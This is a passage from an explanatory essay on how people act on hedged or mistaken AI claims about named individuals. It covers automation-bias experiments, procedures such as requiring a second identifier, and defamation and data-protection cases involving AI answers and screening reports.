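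The design favoured hiding, because human annotators had already identified the wrong facts. Do and Geyer acknowledge that a real system's estimates may be inaccurate, in which case it would remove true facts and leave false ones. The readers who did best had also never seen the false details they were judging, so their success mainly shows that people believe fewer errors when there are fewer to read. This is still a good argument for withholding a claim the assistant has strong reason to think false.

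Making a claim vaguer is much riskier when it is an accusation. In the study's example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s", which is harmless and more likely to be true. The same change could turn "a court convicted Martin Hale of fraud" into "Martin Hale has had legal difficulties", which is also more likely to be true but may do nearly as much damage, and neither the officer nor Hale can check it. An assistant should either state exactly what the source shows or leave the accusation out.

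### How often people open the sources

Hedges, disclaimers and links all depend on the reader to check something. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw AI answers opened at least one link for about 31% to 35% of the questions, but said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Part of the gap may be exaggeration, but some people seem to have counted reading a link's title as using the source. One participant assumed that the AI was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

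Hedges did not significantly change how often people opened the links, though they made people more likely to report doing their own web search. In Do and Geyer's study, people opened the single reference page in 37% to 60% of the tasks. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* is the only experiment here that found a large increase. In it, "I'm not sure" raised source-checking from 30% to 70%, but there were only six participants.

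These figures are probably higher than an assistant would see in ordinary use, because the researchers paid people to answer questions carefully and put the links where they were hard to miss. Links can also make an answer more convincing to people who never open them. Sohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding a citation raised trust even when the source was irrelevant.

People who rely too heavily on AI also seem to read differently from the start. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of 77 people who worked with a model into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. Those who relied on it too heavily often copied whole paragraphs and did not first make sure they understood the task. Some hesitated over the false information but still accepted it. If an officer copies answers this way, a hedge would do little to keep a false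 claim out of an applicant's file.

In the experiments, readers who opened a source only had to check whether it agreed with the answer. The officer also has to check whether the source is about the applicant, by comparing it with the form.

### Tools that direct the checking

To make checking easier, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a tool, described in *U-Lens*, that picks out and ranks doubtful words, sentences and relations in a long AI answer. It explains what might be wrong with each one and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify. In one case it broke a statement about a person's legal work into separate points, such as the city and the law firm, for the reader to check one by one. That could help readers notice when an answer has combined details about different people.

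One study tested U-Lens with 18 people aged 18 to 26, who had to check an AI answer before passing it to a teammate and could make only five checks. Each person checked one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. On average, people wasted 0.13 of their five checks on correct statements with U-Lens, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in about 22 minutes with U-Lens, compared with 29 with the labels. Their verdicts on the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference was not significant.

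The two displays scored sentences the same way, so much of the improvement probably came from how U-Lens presented the doubts. A label marked a whole sentence as weak, and people still had to work out which part to question. But some participants stopped reading the text that U-Lens had not marked, and one said they would never check for an error there. Such readers could miss mistakes the system makes confidently when it confuses people who look alike or share a name, if its estimates don't flag them.

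A housing officer won't spend 22 minutes on one answer about an applicant, so the useful part of U-Lens for this purpose is probably the single line that gives the most doubtful point and the quickest way to settle it.

### Decisions about a named person

None of these experiments asked people to decide what should happen to a named person after reading a hedged AI answer. The tasks were medical questions, trivia, exam questions, logic problems, shopping and puzzles. Do and Geyer's participants read about real people, but they judged whether a fact was correct, and nobody's home or job depended on their judgment. Baum and colleagues' participants did judge individuals, and largely ignored the qualifiers, but they heard sentences about strangers and did not use an AI.

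This gap matters because doubt has different consequences in the two situations. Someone who doubts an AI's answer to a medical question has a reason to look for the right one, but an officer who doubts that Martin Hale has a conviction can offer the flat to somebody else. If ten people have applied and nine have no accusation against them, even a 20% chance of a fraud conviction may seem a good enough reason to pick one of the nine. Hale would then lose the flat even though the officer had understood the hedge, believed it and lowered their estimate by the right amount.

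The officer may also never find out about a mistake. A shopper who buys the wrong product will probably notice, but a landlord who rejects an innocent applicant rents to someone else and sees no sign that anything went wrong. People can therefore learn from experience to distrust an assistant's product advice while still trusting its claims about applicants as much as before.

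## What decision-makers do with a machine's "possible match"

Landlords, car dealers and police officers have acted on automated reports about people for years, and courts and journalists have examined some of their decisions. Many of these reports came with a caveat, such as the label "possible match" or a rule that a match was only a lead.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the machine failed to flag, as when an assistant overlooks a real conviction and the housing officer looks no further. A commission error is following a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when the assistant attributes another man's conviction to Martin Hale and the officer turns him away.

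In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka measured both in a simulated cockpit. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

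Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.2 for those without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Still, they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. A landlord who relies on a fairly accurate report may likewise make fewer mistakes in total, but the report will cause some new ones.

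The students followed the aid even though they thought, on average, that it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Because they already expected it to make some mistakes, a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes would have given them no new information. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, though this is only a correlation.

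In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed much of this to divided attention. Both experts and beginners monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's participants had a joystick task that needed constant attention, and an officer with thirty applications and a ringing telephone is in much the same position.

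Time pressure may make mistakes caused by wrong AI advice worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice. This happened equally often under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate. The 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher than 7%.

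*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
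|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The "AI product" was simulated, and a real one might be wrong less often. But the study's design resembles a letting agent's experience, since ten accurate reports in a row would make the eleventh seem reliable. Landlords also usually have less training for their task than even the inexperienced radiologists had for theirs.

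People defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The officer can compare a year of birth in seconds, so they should be less likely to defer to the answer, but only if it includes one.

### Trials with language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, so it could plausibly make the bias stronger. *Augmentation or erosion* raises this possibility but found no study that tested it directly. Trials with language models have so far given conflicting results on how much bias there is.

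*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a leading language model for diagnosis. Training may help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. Only 20 trainee radiologists took part, so the true effect could be much smaller.

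*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found little sign that the chatbot biased doctors in a randomised trial with real patients. Software did hardly better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups either. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they caught its mistakes, because a few wrong statements would barely change the notes as a whole.

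The closest experiment to the officer's task concerned hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI, but followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time, though typical agreement may have been lower. The participants were also giving an opinion about whom they preferred, whereas the officer can look up whether a conviction belongs to an applicant.

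The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A doctor sees the patient in person and has a professional duty to answer for mistakes, while a landlord who rejects the wrong applicant rarely has to explain it to anyone.

### Ramirez and the "terrorist list"

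In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit bureaus. The salesman then told Ramirez that he was on "a terrorist list" and that Nissan would not sell him the car.

TransUnion sold an add-on that compared people's names with the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, although TransUnion used at least one more identifier to match other data, such as bankruptcies. *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes the report a car salesman received on Ramirez. The report gave Ramirez's year of birth as 1976 and named two listed men with different middle names, one born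 in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The salesman could have cleared Ramirez by reading the page, but he refused to check further and eventually sold the car to Ramirez's wife.

It is less certain that the salesman ignored a hedge. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court describes the alerts as reading "potential match". But the Ninth Circuit quotes the dealer's report as reading "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", and quotes "potential match" from a letter that TransUnion sent Ramirez afterwards. The Ninth Circuit also says that TransUnion had switched its reports to "potential match" three months before the sale, which is hard to reconcile with the quotation from the dealer's report. The case is therefore better evidence that people overlook identifiers than that they overlook hedges. The alert was also literally true, because the names did match, but the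 salesman took it to mean that Ramirez himself was in the database.

The car dealer had little reason to be careful. A merchant who deals with someone on the list can face a harsh fine, while one who refuses loses at most one sale. In this case the dealer still made the sale, because Ramirez's wife bought the car.

Such an alert was almost certain to be false. TransUnion had recently cut its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5% by requiring both names to match exactly. If one car buyer in a million were on the list, a million credit checks would still produce about 5,000 false alerts and one true one. TransUnion presented no data to show that any of its matches was correct.

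Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. Within seven months, the company had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court considered being labeled a "potential terrorist" nearly as harmful as being labeled a "terrorist", which fits the experiments on innuendo. Nobody established how many of the businesses read the alerts or refused anyone because of them.

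### Whether anyone read the alert about Fernandez

In a later case, lawyers did ask the person who handled the report. Marco Fernandez returned from a deployment with the US Navy in 2018 and applied to rent a flat in Maryland. The owner, Dorsey Ridge, bought a screening report from RentGrow. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024), the report's first page recommended rejecting him because of his criminal history, and listed "1 possible match in OFAC name search" among the items to review. The criminal records were not his, and the OFAC match was a different man, Mario Alberto Fernandez Santana, who was seven years older and lived in Mexico.

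The senior property manager, Porsche Kemp, testified that she and her staff read past the result on a report's first page only if it was "reject" or "accept with conditions". She did not know whether she had ever looked at the OFAC section of a report, and she was not "sure what OFAC is". She remembered that Fernandez's application needed review because of the criminal records.

Probably, therefore, nobody used or understood the alert. The one gap in the evidence is the lack of testimony from the leasing agent who dealt most directly with Fernandez, though he said she never mentioned the alert to him. The court found nothing to suggest that anyone had read and understood the alert, and held that Fernandez could not sue over it. One of the three judges called this "a close call".

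The false criminal records produced a "reject" verdict at the top of the page, and Dorsey Ridge followed it. The other error, a hedged alert, did not affect the verdict, and the staff apparently ignored it. This was lucky for Fernandez, but staff with the same habit would also have missed a serious and accurate warning under an "accept". If an assistant puts "No concerns" at the top of an answer about Martin Hale and its doubts below, some officers will probably read only the first line.

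Kemp described the practice at one company, so we can't tell from her testimony how common it is among landlords. But she was testifying under oath about her ordinary work, which makes her account more realistic than an experiment whose participants know researchers are studying how they read.

### Police and facial recognition

Facial-recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with those in a database and returns the most similar faces. Some police departments have written rules that allow officers to treat a match only as a lead. Officers have more training in weighing evidence than landlords do, and their errors have greater consequences, so one would expect them to follow these rules.

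The Washington Post reviewed documents from 23 police departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after AI matches without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, according to an extract on Slashdot. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) adds that these departments ignored local standards. In most cases they also failed to collect basic information such as alibis, and disregarded contrary evidence. One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent ties to the crime scene. He needed more than two years to clear his name, according to the text of the investigation in the AI Incident Database.

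A Kentucky case suggests that officers may act against a written warning about matches. Police in the town of Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the department's policy does not let a face recognition match establish identity on its own, and the detective relied on one anyway. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit to continue, but no trial has tested the allegation.

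The caveat can also disappear when one person passes a match to another. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes a bank investigator who told police in two counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as a Ms Williams, a suspect in an earlier case. The detectives compared the photographs and thought they looked similar, but did not check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, could have been in Maryland at the time. Her social media posts, tagged with locations in Oklahoma, would have shown that she was the wrong person.

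Fifteen of 23 departments made at least one such arrest, but that is not an error rate. Nobody knows how many false matches officers checked and dropped, because those rarely reach a newspaper. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, which must leave out people who never learned that software had picked them. The cases do show that a written rule was not enough to stop trained investigators from acting on a match alone.

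### Requiring a second identifier

If advice to check is unreliable, an organisation can make a check compulsory. The most obvious check is to compare a second identifier, such as a date of birth, which would have cleared Ramirez immediately. In Sandra Cortez's earlier case against TransUnion, another appeals court had already pointed out that the company could compare birth dates.

The second identifier has to be independent of whatever produced the match. In the Williams case, the detectives checked only the resemblance that the software had already used to select her. Suppose the software returns ten lookalikes, one of whom is the criminal, and a detective comparing photographs would accept the criminal and 90% of the others. By the formula used for the five Martin Hales, a visual match raises the chance that a given person is the criminal only from 10% to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 11%.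 If only 2% of innocent lookalikes were near the bank that day, finding that the person was there raises the chance from 10% to 1/(1 + 9 × 0.02), or about 85%.

How long a check takes depends on who does it. Software can compare two birth dates almost instantly and withhold the alert if they differ, so the salesman is never tempted to act on it. A person with both dates at hand needs perhaps a minute or two, while a detective may need days to check an alibi. The rule is easy to weaken because staff under pressure will accept whichever identifier they already have. For Martin Hale, that might be the county the officer typed into the search.

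### Recording one's own judgment first

Another procedure requires people to decide before they see the machine's advice. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that it reduces overreliance. This is probably because people who have already decided notice when the advice differs from their decision.

A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), suggests that the order may matter less for accuracy. Doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion, and both orders improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first, but still dropped 38 correct judgments after seeing wrong advice.

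The procedure suits diagnosis better than background checks, because a radiologist can judge a mammogram unaided, while the officer has no basis for guessing whether Hale has a conviction. The officer could instead assess Hale's income and references first, and write down which details would have to match before a criminal record counts against him. That would make it harder for the officer to lower the standard after reading something alarming.

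This takes a few minutes for each applicant, including the many whose search finds nothing. It will probably become less effective as officers learn to write the noncommittal "suitable, subject to checks" every time.

### Telling the person concerned

The person a claim is about often knows at once that it is false. Fernandez explained that the criminal records belonged to someone else, and Dorsey Ridge approved him two days after rejecting him. His explanation easily corrected a mistake that neither the software nor the staff had caught.

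Defendants cannot contest a facial recognition match they don't know about. beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* summarizes a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants they had used the software.

A notice helps only if it states the claim and explains how to dispute it. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a credit report that did not mention the alert. It then sent a separate letter telling him he was a potential match, but not how to dispute it. The two notices left him confused and unsure what other businesses would see. He cancelled a family holiday abroad and consulted a lawyer before TransUnion removed the alert.

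Timing also matters. Fernandez got his flat after a rejection, but another applicant might have taken it during those two days. Notifying the applicant before the decision avoids this risk, though the flat stays empty a little longer. It also leaves the applicant to prove that he is not someone he has never heard of, which may be hard. The officer can make this easier by asking for one specific fact, such as a middle name. American credit-reporting law requires some notices of this kind.

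### Adding a second reviewer

Skitka found no benefit from adding a second person in another experiment with the simulated cockpit. The 48 pairs, in which both members were responsible for noticing events, made as many omission and commission errors as the 48 students who worked alone. The second member also had multiplication problems to solve, so a reviewer with no other work might do better, but most offices would give the reviewer other work.

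Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. This may be because each member relies on the other to look, or because the second person often sees only the first person's conclusion. A judge who approves an arrest warrant is a second reviewer, but officers who leave facial recognition out of their applications are "hiding or burying the unreliable step", according to Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project quoted in The Daily Record (2026). The judge then sees an identification and has no reason to question it.

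The officer's manager would be in the same position if the file said only "fraud conviction found". To add anything, the manager needs the original articles and the application form, and should ideally compare them before learning what the officer decided. This check roughly doubles the staff time for each decision, so it makes sense mainly for refusals.

### How checks turn into box-ticking

In the same experiment, Skitka tested the simplest ways to make people verify. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but it made no detectable difference. Each student also received one of three kinds of training.

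| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must verify them | 3.31 |
| You must verify them, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it did not reduce omission errors. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, because even the best-trained students followed more than two in six wrong instructions. A landlord who had read about Ramirez might therefore check somewhat more often, but a company should not rely on training alone.

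Officers probably check less over time because most checks find nothing. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 reported convictions are wrong. If comparing birth dates takes two minutes per report and catches 16 of the errors, officers spend 200 minutes, or 12.5 minutes for each error they catch. If the assistant improves until only one report in 100 is wrong, they spend the same 200 minutes to catch at most one error. The check may still be worthwhile for the person it saves, but an officer who has found nothing in the last fifty files will be tempted to skip it.

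When a form asks for a tick beside "identity confirmed", an officer can easily skip the check, since ticking the box takes the same effort either way. It would be better to have the officer copy out the year of birth from both the article and the application. The officer could still invent a year, but that would be lying rather than inattention, and a supervisor can detect it by opening a few of the articles. If the article gives no year of birth, the officer has to leave that space blank, and the organisation can require another identifier before anyone refuses the applicant.

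## What disclaimers and hedges count for in law

If the officer skips the checks and turns Martin Hale away because of another man's conviction, Hale may want to sue the company that runs the assistant. The company will probably point to its warnings. Courts have begun to rule on this defence, mostly in defamation cases, and have reached different results.

Defamation is, roughly, publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a claimant usually has to show that someone other than the claimant received the statement, that a reasonable reader could take it as fact, that the publisher was at fault, and often that the statement did harm. To show fault, a private individual usually has to prove carelessness, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A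 disclaimer may affect how readers take the statement, and it may also suggest that the company was careful.

### A reader who did not believe the answer

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in a case where the only known reader had strong reasons to doubt the answer. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit in which a gun-rights group accused a state attorney general of harassing it. ChatGPT correctly summarised passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it could not open web pages, but after he tried repeatedly, it wrote that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money.

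In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had received warnings from ChatGPT that it had no internet access and no knowledge past a certain date, and OpenAI had stated in its general disclaimers that ChatGPT could be wrong. He also knew about the real lawsuit and established within an hour and a half that the answer was false.

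The court also found no evidence of carelessness. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered nothing in response. Walters also admitted that the answer had done him no harm.

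Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak for us to learn much from it. He points out that if disclaimers were enough to defeat such claims, bringing them would be pointless. The court did not decide that disclaimers alone were enough, because it also relied on Riehl's own knowledge and ChatGPT's specific warnings.

A housing officer is in a very different position from Riehl. The officer knows nothing about Hale's past, and an assistant that has just searched the web gives no sign that it can't answer the question. Only the general disclaimer would remain of the facts that helped OpenAI on the first ground. Hale could also show that he lost a flat.

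### Proving what readers saw

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is at a much earlier stage. He alleges that between August and October 2025, Google's AI made 22 false statements about him and cited sources it had invented. One of the statements was that he had a 2001 assault conviction. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the AI's answers. Judge Adams (2026) declined to weigh the warnings yet because the court had no evidence of their wording, their prominence, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck saw them. A company that wants to rely on a disclaimer may therefore need records of what each user's screen showed, which are harder to keep if the company often changes the design.

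Adams also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand its defamatory meaning. Riehl's private doubts would therefore have helped OpenAI less in Delaware, though Google can still argue later that no reasonable reader would have taken the answers as fact.

The ruling doesn't show that Starbuck will win, because at this stage a Delaware judge accepts the facts alleged in the complaint and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Adams let Starbuck rely on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. If the model invented criminal records, it may well have invented that number too. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

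The same argument about disclaimers came up in James Keene's suit in a federal court in Illinois. Keene's story became the television series *Black Bird*, in which he befriends Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in prison. Keene alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for several murders, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025). Hall is serving a life sentence, so the system may have confused the two men because they appear in the same story, even though their names are different.

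Google argued in January 2026 that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue that September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. In both cases, Google's general notice was not enough to end the suit before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

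### Telling the company about a mistake

Both men rely heavily on having warned Google. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023. A Google employee tried to help him, failed, and resigned about two months later. Starbuck then wrote to Google in July and August 2025, and all 22 statements in his suit came after those letters. Keene says he first complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised, but that Overviews still contained false claims about him in late September 2026.

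These complaints matter because both men are suing as public figures and have to prove actual malice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, explains that any knowledge that a statement is false has to be Google's as a company, not its AI's. A letter identifying a particular false statement is good evidence of that knowledge if it reaches the people responsible. A general disclaimer is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that Google knows some answers are wrong.

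An assistant's own estimates could conceivably count too. Suppose the company logged that the assistant gave the claim about Hale a 20% chance of being true and then stated it without a hedge. Hale's lawyers could argue that the company had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. This argument seems to be untested, and it could discourage companies from estimating or recording uncertainty.

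### The Munich ruling

A German court, the Munich regional court LG München I, went further than the American courts by treating an AI Overview as Google's own statement in its judgment of 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26).

The claimants were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme". The Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers.

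Google replied that it was only operating a search engine. German case law and the EU's Digital Services Act protect search engines that merely list other people's content, and make them liable only if they fail to act after being notified of an obvious violation (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). The court held that this protection did not apply, because the Overview used its own words and structure and asserted a connection that none of the linked pages made. If the protection had applied, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the claim.

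Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse the person who made it. It compared the Overview to a magazine cover. Some people read only the cover, so a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own. The court added that Overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

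The Georgia court assumed a more careful reader than the Munich court did. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that the Georgia court's test allows the reader "time for reflection". The Munich court's assumption that readers hurry seems more realistic, at least for ordinary searches, because people who saw AI answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened a link for only about a third of the questions.

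The two cases also differed in whether the claimant had to prove fault. Walters did, and OpenAI's disclaimers were part of the evidence that it had been careful. The publishers wanted an order to stop the statements, and German law grants one without proof of fault. Care is therefore no defence to such an order, though it might matter if the publishers later asked for damages.

The Munich judgment leaves open what difference a prominent warning would have made. The court observed that the text of the Overviews gave no hint that they might be unreliable, so it did not have to decide the question. Later Overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still made the order because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and its algorithms might produce the old text again.

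There are other reasons to be cautious about this ruling. It came from an interim proceeding, in which the parties had to make their facts credible rather than prove them fully. The claimants were companies, not individuals. It was also a first-instance ruling, which a higher court could overturn.

A Frankfurt court had read an Overview more generously in September 2025. Plastic surgeons sought an injunction over a summary about penis enlargement, and the court refused because the summary was "ultimately not false" in its full context, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The court accepted that Google could be liable for an Overview that was objectively wrong. The case concerned medical information and competition, so it is only a rough comparison. But if a court reads the whole text, a correction in the fourth sentence may excuse a misleading first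 sentence, even though some readers will stop before they reach the correction.

### Why "reportedly" is a weak defence

Under the repetition rule in England, the United States and many other countries, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if they had made it themselves. This makes it difficult for a company to avoid liability by having its assistant attribute accusations to somebody else.

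Suppose an assistant writes, "The local newspaper reports that Martin Hale committed fraud." The sentence is true if the newspaper printed the story. But to defend it as true in an English court, the company behind the assistant would have to prove that Hale committed fraud, not just that the newspaper reported it. Without this rule, people could safely spread lies by quoting whoever told them first.

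"Allegedly" can help in a more limited way, by changing what the statement means. English courts often distinguish between saying that a man is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect him, and that there are grounds to investigate him. A hedge may move a statement from the first meaning to one of the others, which leaves the publisher with less to prove. But the publisher generally still has to point to something the man did, not just to other people's suspicions. Judges also consider the text as a whole, so one "allegedly" does little if the rest of the paragraph implies he is guilty.

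Attribution is more useful when the source is a court. Many legal systems protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, even if an accusation made there is false. "Prosecutors told the court that Hale had forged invoices, and the jury acquitted him" might qualify, although it is unclear how far this protection covers an AI's summary.

An inaccurate report gets no such protection. ChatGPT attributed an accusation against Walters to a lawsuit that did not contain it. Keene's complaint alleges a similar mistake with an ordinary source, in which the Overview reported that he had a life sentence "according to Wikipedia" when the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

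England's Court of Appeal held in *Newstead v. London Express Newspaper* (1940) that a report that is true of one person can still defame another with the same name. The newspaper had reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old man from Camberwell in London, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman with that name, but a hairdresser called Harold Newstead, of about the same age and from the same district, sued. The jury awarded him a farthing, then the smallest British coin.

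The newspaper could have avoided the problem by printing the barman's occupation. An assistant could likewise include whatever identifiers its sources give. "A court convicted a Martin Hale of fraud" is risky for both Hale and the company. Adding "reportedly" hardly reduces that risk, but adding the convicted man's age, town and middle name does, because readers can then see that he is a different Martin Hale.

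In German law, a conclusion that readers can recognise as conjecture generally counts as an opinion, and opinions have more protection than factual claims. But the Munich court prohibited the softer statement that there were "indications" of fraud. The opinion rested on a false connection, and the court gave it less weight because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

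The court was more lenient about claims that readers might infer. It refused to prohibit the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions dishonestly, because the Overviews had not stated it. German courts prohibit an implied claim only if it is factual and readers are more or less forced to infer it. An assistant could therefore damage Hale's reputation through innuendo without breaking the law.

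### Duties to be accurate

Defamation law usually helps only after someone has published a falsehood, but data-protection law imposes a duty in advance. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase any that is wrong. The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR because it protects people, not companies.

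In March 2025 the privacy group noyb relied on this duty in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

The correct details make the case particularly worrying. The officer's best way to rule out a namesake is to compare identifiers, and here several would have matched. The matches would have shown that the answer was about the right man but not that the crime had happened, and a careless reader could easily take them as proof of both.

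noyb argued that a small notice about possible mistakes doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. This is a stronger argument than it would be in defamation law, because the duty does not depend on whether a reader believes the data. OpenAI could reply that the regulation requires only reasonable steps and that no developer can remove every error from a language model. ChatGPT later began to search the web for answers about people, and noyb accepted that it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but objected that the false data might remain inside the model.

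The GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal convictions, even when it is accurate, and an organisation generally needs specific legal authority to use it. These rules apply to the housing provider as well as the AI company, so an officer may break them by copying even a correct answer from the assistant into Hale's file.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus and tenant-screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". A wrong report breaks this rule only if the company's procedures were unreasonable.

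In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that helps enforce the Act, said in guidance that matching records to people by name alone does not meet this standard. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act, and people can still sue. Before the guidance existed, the jury in Sergio Ramirez's case had found that TransUnion violated the standard by matching on first and last name. Screening companies that match by name alone therefore still run a serious legal risk, but they are less likely to face action by a federal agency.

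Under the Act, an employer must show an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. A landlord can wait until after the rejection to tell the applicant about the report, but must name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute it. The company normally has 30 days to investigate.

Hale would probably get none of this if the officer asked a general assistant. The Act covers companies that regularly collect or evaluate information about people to supply such reports, and a general assistant probably does not qualify. American law may therefore protect him better against a screening company's "possible match" than against a chatbot's flat statement that he is a criminal.

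A company that does sell such reports can't escape the Act with a disclaimer. Spokeo, a people-search website, marketed its profiles to recruiters. It later changed its terms to forbid customers from using the profiles for hiring, but the Federal Trade Commission still accused it of breaking the Act. Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle the case.

### Protecting the company or the applicant

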